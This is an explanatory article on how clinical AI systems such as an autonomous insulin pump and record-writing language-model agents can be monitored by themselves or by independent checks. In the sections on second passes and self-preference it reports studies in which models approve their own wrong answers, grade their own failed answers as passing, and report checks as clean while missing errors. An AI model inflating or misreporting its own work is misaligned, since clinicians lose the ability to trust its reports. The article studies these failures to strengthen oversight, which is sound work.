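# Self-monitoring and independent monitoring of AI in clinical care

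## What it means to monitor a clinical AI system

Monitoring a clinical AI system means observing it during patient care, comparing its behaviour with a standard, and signalling or stepping in when the behaviour departs from that standard. The monitor can be software, a sensor or a person such as a nurse, and it can be part of the AI system or separate from it. The need for monitoring grows as more of these systems act without a clinician checking every step. For example, an infusion pump may change its own rate, and a language-model agent (software that uses the kind of model behind chatbots to carry out tasks on its own) may write in a patient's record or answer a patient's questions. Developers test such systems before release, but no test covers every patient and every ward, so someone or something has to notice when the system goes wrong in use.

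### The SAM project and its insulin pump

The British SAM project examined this problem for an autonomous insulin pump in intensive care. It brought together the University of York, NHS Digital (then a technology body of the health service in England) and the Derby hospitals, and delivered its final report in 2022. The motive, according to the University of York's summary, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, was that staff routinely make errors with intravenous drugs and an autonomous device might reduce them. The team studied the clinical system around the pump more than the pump itself. They wrote four scenarios with different degrees of autonomy and applied three kinds of safety analysis, one of which maps how everyday tasks on the ward depend on each other.

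Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, presented a reference case to 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators. The patient is 68, has type 2 diabetes, pneumonia and sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), and needs insulin through a vein. Without automation, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, starts the pump, and adjusts the rate as blood sugar results come back. The autonomous system picks a treatment protocol from the patient's records, reads blood sugar continuously from a sampling device in a central vein, and adjusts the insulin rate itself within preset limits.

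This pump is hypothetical, and hospitals are still some way from using one like it. It would need a link to the patient's records, and only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected their pumps to records, according to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026). Automatic control of insulin is closer. *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, a randomised pilot trial from 2026, followed 49 surgical inpatients with diabetes. Patients on the automated system spent 76.4% of the time in the target blood sugar range, against 61.2% for those on a conventional pump, and neither group had an episode of severely low blood sugar. However, these patients were having planned surgery, and sepsis makes blood sugar much harder to manage.

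The project's practical guidance, the University of York's *Handling change during operation*, warns that once the pump does the work, clinicians may lose track of the patient's situation and so be less able to step in. It therefore advises designers to define a monitoring architecture and to consider "whether the AI simply monitors itself", whether "another element of the care system" does so independently, or whether to use "a combination of both". It does not recommend one option over the others.

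In self-monitoring, the AI system checks its own inputs, outputs or confidence. This includes a second pass by the same model over its own answer. In independent monitoring, another part of the care system does the checking, without relying on the AI system's judgement. Combined monitoring uses both.

Three scenes from the project's final report show how these designs differ in practice. In one, the pump's software predicts that it will soon lose control of the patient's blood sugar and alerts the nurse, who takes over. Self-monitoring catches this problem, but the warning comes from the same system that sets the dose.

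In another scene, the pump changes to a different dosing scale (the table that sets an insulin rate for each band of blood sugar) at 70% confidence against 30%, and shows an uncertainty marker. Self-monitoring produces the marker, but the marker can't correct a wrong scale. A clinician has to notice it and check the choice against the patient, so catching the error this way counts as combined monitoring. If the clinician glances at the 70% and moves on, there is only one check, because the clinician is relying on the pump's own confidence estimate.

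In the remaining case, a clinician notices that a septic patient needs tighter blood sugar control than the pump is providing. Only independent monitoring catches this, because the pump is meeting its own target and so has no loss of control to forecast and no particular reason to report low confidence. A member of staff interviewed by Sujan and colleagues listed some of the things that disturb blood sugar in such a patient: steroids, adrenaline, starting or stopping feed, and the sugar solution used to deliver some other drugs. As Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence*, the pump can allow for a treatment only if someone has documented it.

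All three are written scenes. They establish what each design could catch, and leave open how often it would.

### What counts as unsafe behaviour

Unsafe behaviour is an action, omission or state of the AI system that could cause or contribute to patient harm. The definition includes potential harm because a monitor that detects only actual harm is too late to be of much use. A system can therefore behave unsafely even if the patient happens to be unharmed.

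Wrong actions are the easiest to picture. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) also use the example of an autonomous insulin pump, which cuts the infusion without medical need just as the patient's blood sugar spikes. The patient's blood sugar rises too high, and the patient may die if they have complicating illnesses or if no clinician notices the cut.

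An omission can do the same harm and be harder to notice. In another example from Hawkins and colleagues, blood sugar rises and the pump registers the rise correctly, but it keeps the infusion at the current rate. A monitor that checked only the sensor would detect no fault. To identify such cases, Hawkins and colleagues compare the patient's real state with the pump's estimate of it at each decision point, then consider every option: raise the rate, lower it, hold it or stop. Because this method treats holding the rate as a decision, it makes omissions something a monitor can check.

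For language models, harm by omission may be a larger problem than harm by commission. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models from six different developers on both, and omission was higher in every one. Mean omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 and commission scores from 0.09 to 0.61, on a scale where an empty answer counted as 4. The exact values deserve some caution, because about half of GPT-5.2's omission score came from 18 empty answers out of 125, and Opus did the scoring in a comparison where Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest omission score. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical recommendations, also accounts for omission by including a "do nothing" comparator, which measures how much harm follows if nobody acts. A monitor that reads only what an agent has written will have trouble detecting omissions, because a missing allergy or a missing instruction to go to hospital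 leaves no faulty sentence to find.

A system can also be unsafe because of the conditions it is operating in. Developers show that a system is acceptably safe under certain conditions, and outside them that evidence no longer applies, even if every dose so far has been correct. The range of conditions can have gaps. Hawkins and colleagues mention an image-recognition system for tumours that suits patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because those were the ages in its training data. A monitor can easily check a patient's age, but not the undocumented steroid. A pump that has left its intended conditions without any sign of it is in much the same position as the one with the septic patient.

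Drift is a gradual change in patients, data or the model that lowers performance after deployment. For example, a hospital might start admitting sicker patients, or a supplier might update the model behind a record-writing agent. Each output may still look reasonable, so finding drift requires surveillance over many cases.

### The parts of a monitor

Every monitor has something it observes, a standard for comparison, a rule for deciding when the difference is large enough to require a response, and the response itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, adds how often the signal updates, the deadline for the response, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. A monitor is incomplete if its designer leaves any of these unspecified, however good the software is.

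A monitor can catch only problems that show up in what it observes. A software check on the pump might read blood sugar and infusion rate. A nurse sees those and also the feed, the other drips and the patient's face. One intensive care nurse told Sujan and colleagues that the decision to change a rate is "not just about numbers", and that looking at a patient is sometimes enough to know that the day will go badly. Being able to judge a patient this way gives clinicians an advantage as monitors, though it is hard to write into a specification and harder to measure.

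The standard may be a fixed limit on the dose, a prediction of how blood sugar ought to respond, or a clinician's judgement. Hawkins and colleagues consider defining these bounds correctly one of the biggest challenges in run-time monitoring. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains part of the reason. Conventional safety monitors check properties that experts derive by analysing the whole system. With machine learning, someone has to translate a property such as "do not let blood sugar fall dangerously low" into a criterion for the output of a model whose inner workings don't correspond to clinical concepts. A monitor can avoid some of this difficulty by ignoring those inner workings and checking the result against another source of observation.

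A monitor also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. A member of the Derby hospital's education staff gave interviewers the example of a pump already delivering the regime's maximum of four millilitres of insulin solution an hour to a patient whose blood sugar is still 25 after 15 minutes. The staff member asked whether the pump should go to six, eight or twelve, and at what point it should signal that something else is wrong. An early alarm will often be false, but waiting leaves the patient untreated for longer. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and timeliness. They don't offer a threshold, and a single one might not suit every patient.

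The response can be a message, a block on the proposed action, or a handover, which transfers control from the AI system to a clinician. A handover also needs a safe state, a condition chosen to avoid endangering the patient, which the system enters when it gives up control. Under SAM's guidance, designers should define both the handover and the safe state, but the guidance doesn't specify whether the AI should then switch off or stay in "hot standby". Hawkins and colleagues also describe a milder response, in which the pump may have to hold its current rate if it loses its connection to the patient's electronic record, until the connection returns or a clinician acts. Holding the rate was dangerous when blood sugar was rising, so even this cautious response needs a time limit or someone to watch the patient.

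The effect of any of these responses depends on its timing. A check during care works best at the action boundary, after the AI proposes an action and before the action is carried out, because afterwards the monitor can only limit the damage. For the pump, the boundary is between calculating the rate and running the motor that pushes the syringe. For an agent, it is between writing a draft and adding it to the patient's record or sending it to the patient's phone.

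Reviewing many cases later cannhelp a patient who has already received the wrong dose, but it can reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a pump that needs correcting slightly more often each month. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a run-time monitor should also be able to track such trends, since worsening performance may be an early sign of unsafe behaviour. The same recorded data can support both run-time checks and later review, but even a good monthly audit cannot replace a check that can stop a dose before it is given.

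### Measuring what a monitor catches

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe behaviours that a monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe behaviours that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are justified. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 dosing decisions and 100 of them are unsafe (the figures are invented):

| | Unsafe decisions | Safe decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
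| Monitor raises an alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Monitor stays silent | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Both sound good. Precision is 90 out of 585, about 15%, so a nurse who answers every alarm finds nothing wrong more than five times out of six. The reason is that safe decisions vastly outnumber unsafe ones, and 5% of a large number is a lot of alarms. If *p* is the share of decisions that are unsafe, then

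precision = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*)).

If unsafe decisions become ten times rarer and the monitor stays the same, its precision drops below 2%, so each alarm from the safer pump is less likely to indicate an unsafe decision.

The alarm threshold also affects these figures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that detects when software agents repeat themselves. At a strict setting, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2%, with 86.4% precision. The paper recommends the strict setting when an alarm triggers an automatic intervention and the looser one when it alerts a person. Clinical monitors are unlikely to be as precise. On the same set of tasks, the paper reports a "lift" of 1.02 for its monitor. If lift has its usual meaning, precision divided by *p*,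 those agents failed so often that an alarm barely raised the probability of failure.

Before calculating these measures, evaluators have to decide what to count and who judges whether a behaviour was unsafe. If a pump can change its rate every five minutes and wrongly holds it for an hour, that could count as one omission or twelve, and the choice may change all three measures. To judge safety across 100 clinical cases and their variants, *First, do NOHARM* used 12,747 annotations from 29 physicians. A hospital evaluating a monitor on its own wards would need some form of this review.

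Good detection does not guarantee that acting on the alarms helps. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by AI models. The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on detection and timing scores, but none of the 15 that tested whether intervening on their alarms gave a better overall result than never intervening. These counts don't carry over to a ward, because the tests involved robots rather than patients and the comparisons overlap. But the same problem might occur there. An insulin alarm can be correct and still reach the nurse too late, or prompt a change to a worse dose.

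## How an AI system monitors itself

An AI system can check itself at several points in its work. It can reject data that look wrong, attach a confidence score to an answer, produce the answer several times and compare the results, review a finished answer, or predict that it will soon be unable to do its job. Each method finds some kinds of error and misses others, so a hospital needs to know which methods a supplier means when it says a system monitors itself.

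### Rejecting poor or unfamiliar inputs

The first check comes before the system calculates anything. The pump's software can test whether a blood sugar reading has arrived on time and falls within a possible range, then compare it with the previous reading. A drop from 14 to 3 mmol/L (millimoles per litre) within a minute suggests a faulty sensor or a diluted sample, because a patient's blood sugar doesn't fall that fast. The software can request a fresh sample before it changes the rate. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes similar checks for language-model agents, in which the agent flags missing data, inconsistencies and unreliable recommendations for a clinician to review.

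A more ambitious check tests whether the patient resembles the patients in the training data. Developers choose some features, such as age, weight and kidney function, and measure how far a new case lies from the training cases. If the distance exceeds a limit they set, the system won't act alone. The limit is hard to choose because very sick patients may be rare in the training data. A strict limit sends them back to a busy nurse, while a loose one lets the pump dose them on little evidence.

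Input checks can detect a disconnected sensor, a missing test result or a patient outside the intended group, but not a plausible but wrong value or a fact that nobody recorded, such as a patient's steroid use.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score estimates the probability that an answer is right. Developers can get one from a language model by asking it to write a number, or by reading the probabilities it computes for each possible next word while it generates the answer. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" serves as the confidence in option B.

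A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort *n* answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ ÷ *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

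where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*. Suppose 80 out of 100 answers carry 95% confidence and 72 of them are right, while the other 20 carry 60% confidence and 10 are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, compared six models' stated confidence with their accuracy on medical exam questions. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties, which gave 12,000 answers across the six models. They showed each answer back to the model that gave it and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100.

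| Model | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration varied more by specialty than by model. Averaged across models, expected calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A hospital that looked only at a model's overall calibration error could therefore miss a department where the model's confidence scores are much less trustworthy.

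Boie and colleagues ran no significance tests on these differences and didn't control for question difficulty. With 100 questions per specialty, chance alone can produce gaps of a few points. They also interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, which doesn't follow because ECE also counts underconfidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has the same ECE.

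Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence for every answer has an expected calibration error of zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones because they all have the same score. Boie and colleagues point out that when the scores do vary, a threshold that withholds more wrong answers will also withhold more correct ones.

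A model's internal probabilities may be a better signal of whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, from 2025, compared the two on 2,487 US exam questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The internal probabilities scored better in every model, though only slightly for GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10). Small models did badly. Phi-3-Mini's stated confidence scored 0.42, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 50% every time.

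A confidence score can show when a system is uncertain, such as when the pump chooses between two dosing scales at 70% against 30%. If those figures are calibrated, the pump picks the wrong scale in about three out of ten such cases, so a clinician has good reason to check. The score can't flag an error that the system makes with high confidence.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A system can check itself by running the question several times and raising an alarm if the answers disagree. This reveals unstable errors, where the model is close to guessing.

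Comparing a model's answers across repeated runs can't reveal an error the model makes consistently. Suppose a model picks the right dose in 80% of runs. In five independent runs, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If the model instead picks the same wrong dose in 80% of runs, perhaps because it has learned an outdated guideline, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time, and the runs will agree just as much.

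Repeating the calculation is useless for a pump that runs a fixed formula, because the same inputs always give the same rate. Developers could instead vary the inputs slightly, within the sensor's known error, and see whether the rate changes much. This would show how sensitive the rate is to sensor error, but a rate that barely changes can still be wrong.

### A second pass by the same model

An AI system can monitor itself by having the model review its own finished answer. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, found such methods in 10 of its studies and reported that the model typically drafts an answer, checks it for errors, and revises it. Some systems assign the check to a critic, a component built for that purpose.

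Since at least 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether a model can improve its answers by reviewing them. That year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Tests on medical questions have mostly given similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini review their answers up to ten times. Accuracy on US licensing questions rose by about one percentage point (from 87.8% to 88.8% for GPT-4o). It fell by about two points for both models on questions about research abstracts, and stayed the same or dropped slightly on Spanish specialist exams.

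The main problem seems to be that the model accepts too many of its own answers. GPT-4o kept its first answer in more than 85% of cases on every set. On the research abstracts, 29.2% of its first answers were wrong, so even if it changed only wrong answers, it must have accepted nearly half of its errors.

Asking a model to reconsider its answers doesn't solve this. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, from December 2025, followed each of 376 questions with "Are you sure?" The four models changed 92 answers between them and ended up with four fewer correct. *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction to reconsider improved accuracy on images of urine samples by 7.6% but made almost no difference on images of blood smears or parasites.

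All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but results from newer ones suggest that the task matters as well as the model. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks outside medicine. On logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, a second pass removed about 66% of errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, it changed up to 13.25% from right to wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used in place of Gemini 3 Pro on one set of expert questions, corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong.

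An AI agent that writes patient records can easily check some of its own work. It can compare a prescription with the allergy list, recalculate a dose from the patient's weight, or confirm that a discharge letter mentions every current drug. It is much harder to check whether the treatment suits the patient, so a second pass is less likely to help there.

Monitoring also requires less of an AI system than self-correction does. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. A monitor can detect errors and leave the other two steps to a clinician. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that carry out tasks through a computer's command line. The agents checked their completed work 99.5% of the time, and when a check indicated an error, it was right in 92.7% of cases. However, they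 repaired only about half of the errors they had correctly identified, and their checks missed many others. If clinical agents behave the same way, an alarm deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the work is correct.

*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) compared a model's check of its own health advice with the judgement of three pharmacists. In the scenario, a 23-year-old woman who may be pregnant is taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. GPT-4o advised her, then checked the advice for factual errors and contradictions. Its fact-check agreed with the pharmacists 86% of the time and took 42 seconds, while each pharmacist took 18 minutes on average.

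The 86% is less reassuring than it looks, because a check that approves everything will agree with experts most of the time when most of an answer is sound. The pharmacists rated 13 claims as true and three as only mostly true, while GPT-4o rated as true every claim it identified. It therefore missed all the weaknesses the pharmacists found, including that the advice understated the importance of folic acid. The check for contradictions also missed that the advice told the patient in one place to stop isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test and in another to stop immediately.

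GPT-4o also agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 medical statements in a separate set, half of them false. But Ryan and colleagues supplied those statements, so the result shows that the model could judge medical claims, not that it could find its own mistakes. Some studies of "self-correction" have a similar limitation. In *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models*, a 2025 study of questions about myeloma, specialists first identified the inadequate answers and explained what was wrong with them, so the models did not have to find their own errors.

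### Do models favour their own output?

A second pass would be even weaker if models accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical chat answers that graders mark against yes-or-no criteria. Twelve models graded their own answers and each other's. When an answer failed a criterion, GPT-5 was 54% more likely to mark it as met if the answer was its own than if it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11. Six of the 12 models showed no such bias.

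Emergency referrals were among the topics most prone to it, and failing to send a patient to hospital is one of the worst omissions a patient-facing agent can make. However, Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five models as the correct grade, so they measured how far a model departs from other models rather than from clinicians.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found the pattern more widely, in six models. The models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. All six accepted their own errors more often, even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

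Some of these findings may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may be bad at judging any answer to it, including another model's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating the experiments of four earlier studies and replacing the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. They attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no preference for a model's own text in data from an earlier study of bias between AI systems.

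The test closest to clinical work is also inconclusive. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), Gemma-4-31B worked as an agent while a second copy checked its actions. When the researchers replaced the second copy with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate of severe errors changed by −2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 5.9). The 48 scenarios were run only once, so the new checker could have reduced severe errors noticeably or increased them somewhat.

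A model may miss its own error because it favours its own answer or because it can't judge whether the answer is right. The error gets through either way, so the patient is affected equally, but a hospital needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. Having a different model of similar ability check the answer should help if the cause is favouritism, but may not if that model finds the same questions hard.

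### Predicting that a limit is near

The pump in the SAM project also monitored itself by forecasting. At each reading, it used a model of how blood sugar responds to insulin and feeding to project blood sugar forward, and it alerted the nurse if the projection crossed a limit within the time a handover would take.

The University of York's guidance distinguishes soft limits, which the system may cross as a sign that a handover is coming, from hard limits, which it must never exceed. Suppose an insulin pump has a soft limit of 12 mmol/L and a hard limit of 14, and the patient's blood sugar is 11 and rising by 1 every half hour. The pump can forecast that blood sugar will reach the soft limit in 30 minutes and the hard limit in 90, which gives the nurse an hour after the soft limit to take over. The designers must also specify whether the pump spends that hour adjusting the rate, holding it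 steady, or returning to the last rate known to be safe.

Forecasting can reveal a gradual loss of control before it causes harm. Forecasting can't warn of a sudden change, such as someone stopping the patient's feed while the insulin continues, or detect harm that occurs within the limits.

The pump can also compare its forecasts with later readings. If blood sugar is repeatedly higher than predicted, something is raising it, even if the record doesn't show what. A pump could find indirect evidence of an uncharted steroid this way, although it would have to rule out other causes, such as a blocked insulin line.

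### Self-evaluative reliability

In all of these methods, the system judges its own work, and someone has to establish whether that judgement can be trusted. In *Self-evaluative reliability*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) argue that developers should test the reliability of these judgements as a safety property in its own right. Their perspective article offers a definition and a proposal, but no new data to show that the proposal works.

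An AI system's self-assessment can be judged by its repeatability and validity. It is repeatable if the system reaches the same judgement when it assesses the same output again under comparable conditions. It is valid if the judgement agrees with an independent reference, such as a panel of clinicians. A self-assessment can be repeatable without being valid. For example, if an insulin pump's software overestimates how strongly a patient responds to insulin, it will calculate too low a dose, and a review based on the same estimate will approve that dose every time.

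A critic can also report different defects when it repeats a review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared only 52.2% of the defects that either one reported. This variation may help when the aim is to find as many defects as possible, but it makes a single review an unreliable basis for deciding that an answer is safe.

Dinc and Ardic propose that developers validate self-assessment in four steps:

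1. Compare the system's judgements with a predefined reference standard across representative clinical tasks.
2. Set the acceptable level of reliability in advance, according to what the judgement will be used for and what happens if it is wrong.
3. Test again after any change that could affect the judgement.
4. Document the results separately from the system's clinical performance.

They give the example of a system that makes a recommendation and then judges whether a clinician needs to see it. Evaluators would present the same outputs to it repeatedly and compare its decisions with those of an independent clinical reference. The repetition matters because the four steps don't explicitly require it, so a developer could follow them exactly and measure validity but not repeatability.

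The proposal fills a gap in current guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers specify in advance some updates to an AI device and how they will validate them. Dinc and Ardic write that neither that guidance nor the machine-learning principles of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum treats the reliability of self-assessment as something to validate separately. A manufacturer could therefore show that an updated pump still doses well without showing that it can still detect when it is dosing badly.

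Dinc and Ardic acknowledge that direct evidence on this property is scarce. Much of what they cite concerns AI systems that evaluate other systems and often disagree with one another. The studies by Boie and colleagues and by Ryan and colleagues are more relevant, but they compared self-assessments with a reference and did not test whether the assessments were repeatable. The proposal also requires an independent reference, usually from clinicians, initially and after relevant updates, so a hospital that buys a self-monitoring system still needs some independent checking.

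### The case for self-monitoring, and the septic patient

One advantage of self-monitoring is that the system has access to signals an outside observer may never receive, such as the probabilities behind an answer, the margin between two dosing scales, or the difference between a forecast and the next reading. An outside monitor that receives only the final infusion rate has to infer from the patient's response what the pump could have reported directly.

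Self-monitoring is also quick and needs no data transfer. The pump can test a reading and compare it with a forecast before every rate change, which no nurse could do. A separate system would need either its own copy of the patient's data, which raises privacy questions, or a connection that might fail. The pump's internal checks can continue when the hospital network is down.

An AI system that monitors itself can warn of a possible error before it acts, which a check of its finished draft can't do. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, from 2025, before answering a question, models rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to answer it well. An agent could pass a patient's question straight to a clinician when its rating is low, but someone would first have to show that low ratings go with bad answers.

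The septic patient, whose pump is meeting a target that is too loose, is a hard test for these checks. The readings are recent and plausible, so the input checks pass. Good calibration wouldn't lower the pump's confidence, because calibration describes an average over many patients and can hide a group for whom the scores are wrong. Recalculating gives the same rate, and a second pass approves that rate because it uses the same target.

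Self-monitoring can catch some versions of this case. An uncharted steroid may show up in the pump's forecast errors. Developers can also program the pump to request a review of its target whenever a sepsis diagnosis appears in the record. But that works only if someone foresaw the problem and wrote a rule for it; otherwise, the warning has to come from outside the pump.

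## What makes a monitor independent

A warning from outside the pump can still depend on it. A second program on another computer may read the pump's sensor, and a nurse may see only what the pump displays. Independence is a matter of degree and has six dimensions. Each guards against a different kind of failure, so a monitor that is separate from the AI system in five of them can still miss an error because of the sixth.

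### The dimensions of independence

| Dimension | What is separate | Failures it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The monitor uses its own model, rules or reasoning | Errors peculiar to the AI's model or formula |
| Training data | The monitor learned from other cases, or uses no training data | Gaps and biases in the cases the AI learned from |
| Input data or sensor | The monitor takes its own measurement or reads another record | Wrong readings and missing entries |
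| Hardware | The monitor has its own processor, memory, clock and power | Crashes, freezes and corrupted memory |
| Supplier | Another organisation builds the monitor | One company's mistaken assumptions, and its interest in reporting few faults |
| Authority | The alarm reaches someone outside the AI's control who can act on it | Alarms that the AI system overrides or its owner ignores |

A monitor can be separate from the system it checks in some of these dimensions but not others. Two language models from rival companies differ in model and supplier, but they may have learned from much of the same public text. Separation along one dimension can also be partial. Two glucose sensors of the same type are less separate than a sensor and a laboratory test, because a drug that distorts one sensor's readings may also distort the other's.

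Research for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes diversity as a combination of separate attributes and puts particular weight on using different technologies. By that reasoning, a fixed dose limit is a more independent check on a neural network than a second neural network would be.

An evaluator can check whether a monitor could detect a particular error by tracing the error to its cause and asking whether the same cause affects the monitor. If it does, the AI system and its monitor will probably both miss the error for the same reason, which is a shared failure. If it doesn't, the monitor still needs information that reveals the error and a standard that suits the patient. A room thermometer, for example, is completely independent of an insulin pump but lacks the information needed to monitor it.

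### Five hard cases

The table applies the six dimensions to five designs that are hard to classify. "Varies" means the answer depends on how the supplier or hospital sets up the monitor.

| Monitor | Model | Training data | Input | Hardware | Supplier | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model with a checking prompt | No | No | No | Varies | No | Varies |
| Different model reading the same record | Yes | Partly | No | Varies | Varies | Varies |
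| Limit-checking software on the pump's glucose sensor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Varies | Varies |
| Nurse who sees only the AI's dashboard | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Separate monitor from the AI's manufacturer | Varies | Varies | Varies | Yes | No | Varies |

Prompting the same model to check its own output makes the check almost no more independent, and running it on another server separates only the hardware. The prompt can still help the model catch a slip, such as a conflict with the allergy list, but probably not an error it learned in training.

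A different model can catch more errors, but it will probably miss those that come from gaps or mistakes in the record. Suppose a patient is allergic to penicillin, nobody has recorded the allergy, and an agent drafts a prescription for amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. A second model might catch a wrong dose or a clash with another drug, but it would probably approve the amoxicillin because the allergy list doesn't mention penicillin. It could notice the problem only if something else in the record pointed to it, such as an old clinic letter that mentions a rash after penicillin. Asking the patient might reveal the allergy in seconds.

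The same weakness affects software that shares the pump's glucose sensor. Suppose the sensor reads 3 mmol/L too high, and the software raises an alarm when the reading falls below 4. When the patient's real blood sugar is 3, which is dangerously low, both the pump and the software receive a reading of 6, so the pump keeps delivering insulin and the software raises no alarm. The software could catch a pump that calculates the wrong rate or stops responding, but it can't detect this miscalibration, because a constant error leaves every rise and fall looking normal. Testing a blood sample on another device would reveal it.

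A nurse who sees only the AI's dashboard relies on the pump for all the evidence, despite having separate training and judgement, not working for the manufacturer, and being able to stop the pump. If the dashboard shows blood sugar and infusion rate, the nurse may notice a rate that makes no sense for that reading, but not that the reading is false. If it shows only the proposed rate and the pump's confidence, the nurse isn't monitoring independently. A frozen dashboard could also go on showing the last normal values. The nurse can easily remedy this by looking at the patient and checking the feed and the other drips.

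A separate monitor from the AI's manufacturer could catch more than the other four, though it may look the most suspect. With its own sensor and processor and fixed limits, it could detect a miscalibrated pump sensor, a wrong calculation or a crash. It may miss errors that come from the company's assumptions, such as a target range that both products take from the same design document. The company also has a reason to set the alarm threshold so that its pump rarely appears unsafe. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends seeking clear evidence if a manufacturer claims it can monitor safe operation without the hospital's input.

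Dinc and Ardic, who proposed validating self-assessment separately, distinguish only two arrangements. They use "self-evaluation" for a second pass by the same model or any critic built into the same system, and "AI-as-evaluator" for a fully independent external model used solely to evaluate another system. This distinction helps a developer decide what to validate, because the two arrangements may depend on different things and fail in different ways.

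The distinction between self-evaluation and external evaluation is less useful for predicting which errors will get through. If a supplier builds another company's model into an agent as a critic, that counts as self-evaluation. If the hospital runs the same model outside the agent, it may count as an external evaluator. In both cases, the model would probably approve the amoxicillin if it read the same record. The distinction also covers only AI evaluators, so it leaves out nurses, sensors and fixed limits.

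### Diverse monitors in IEC 61508

Engineers in other industries have long had to decide how separate a monitor should be. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is a general standard for electronic and software systems that perform safety functions. The current second edition was published in 2010, and a third should follow in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding.

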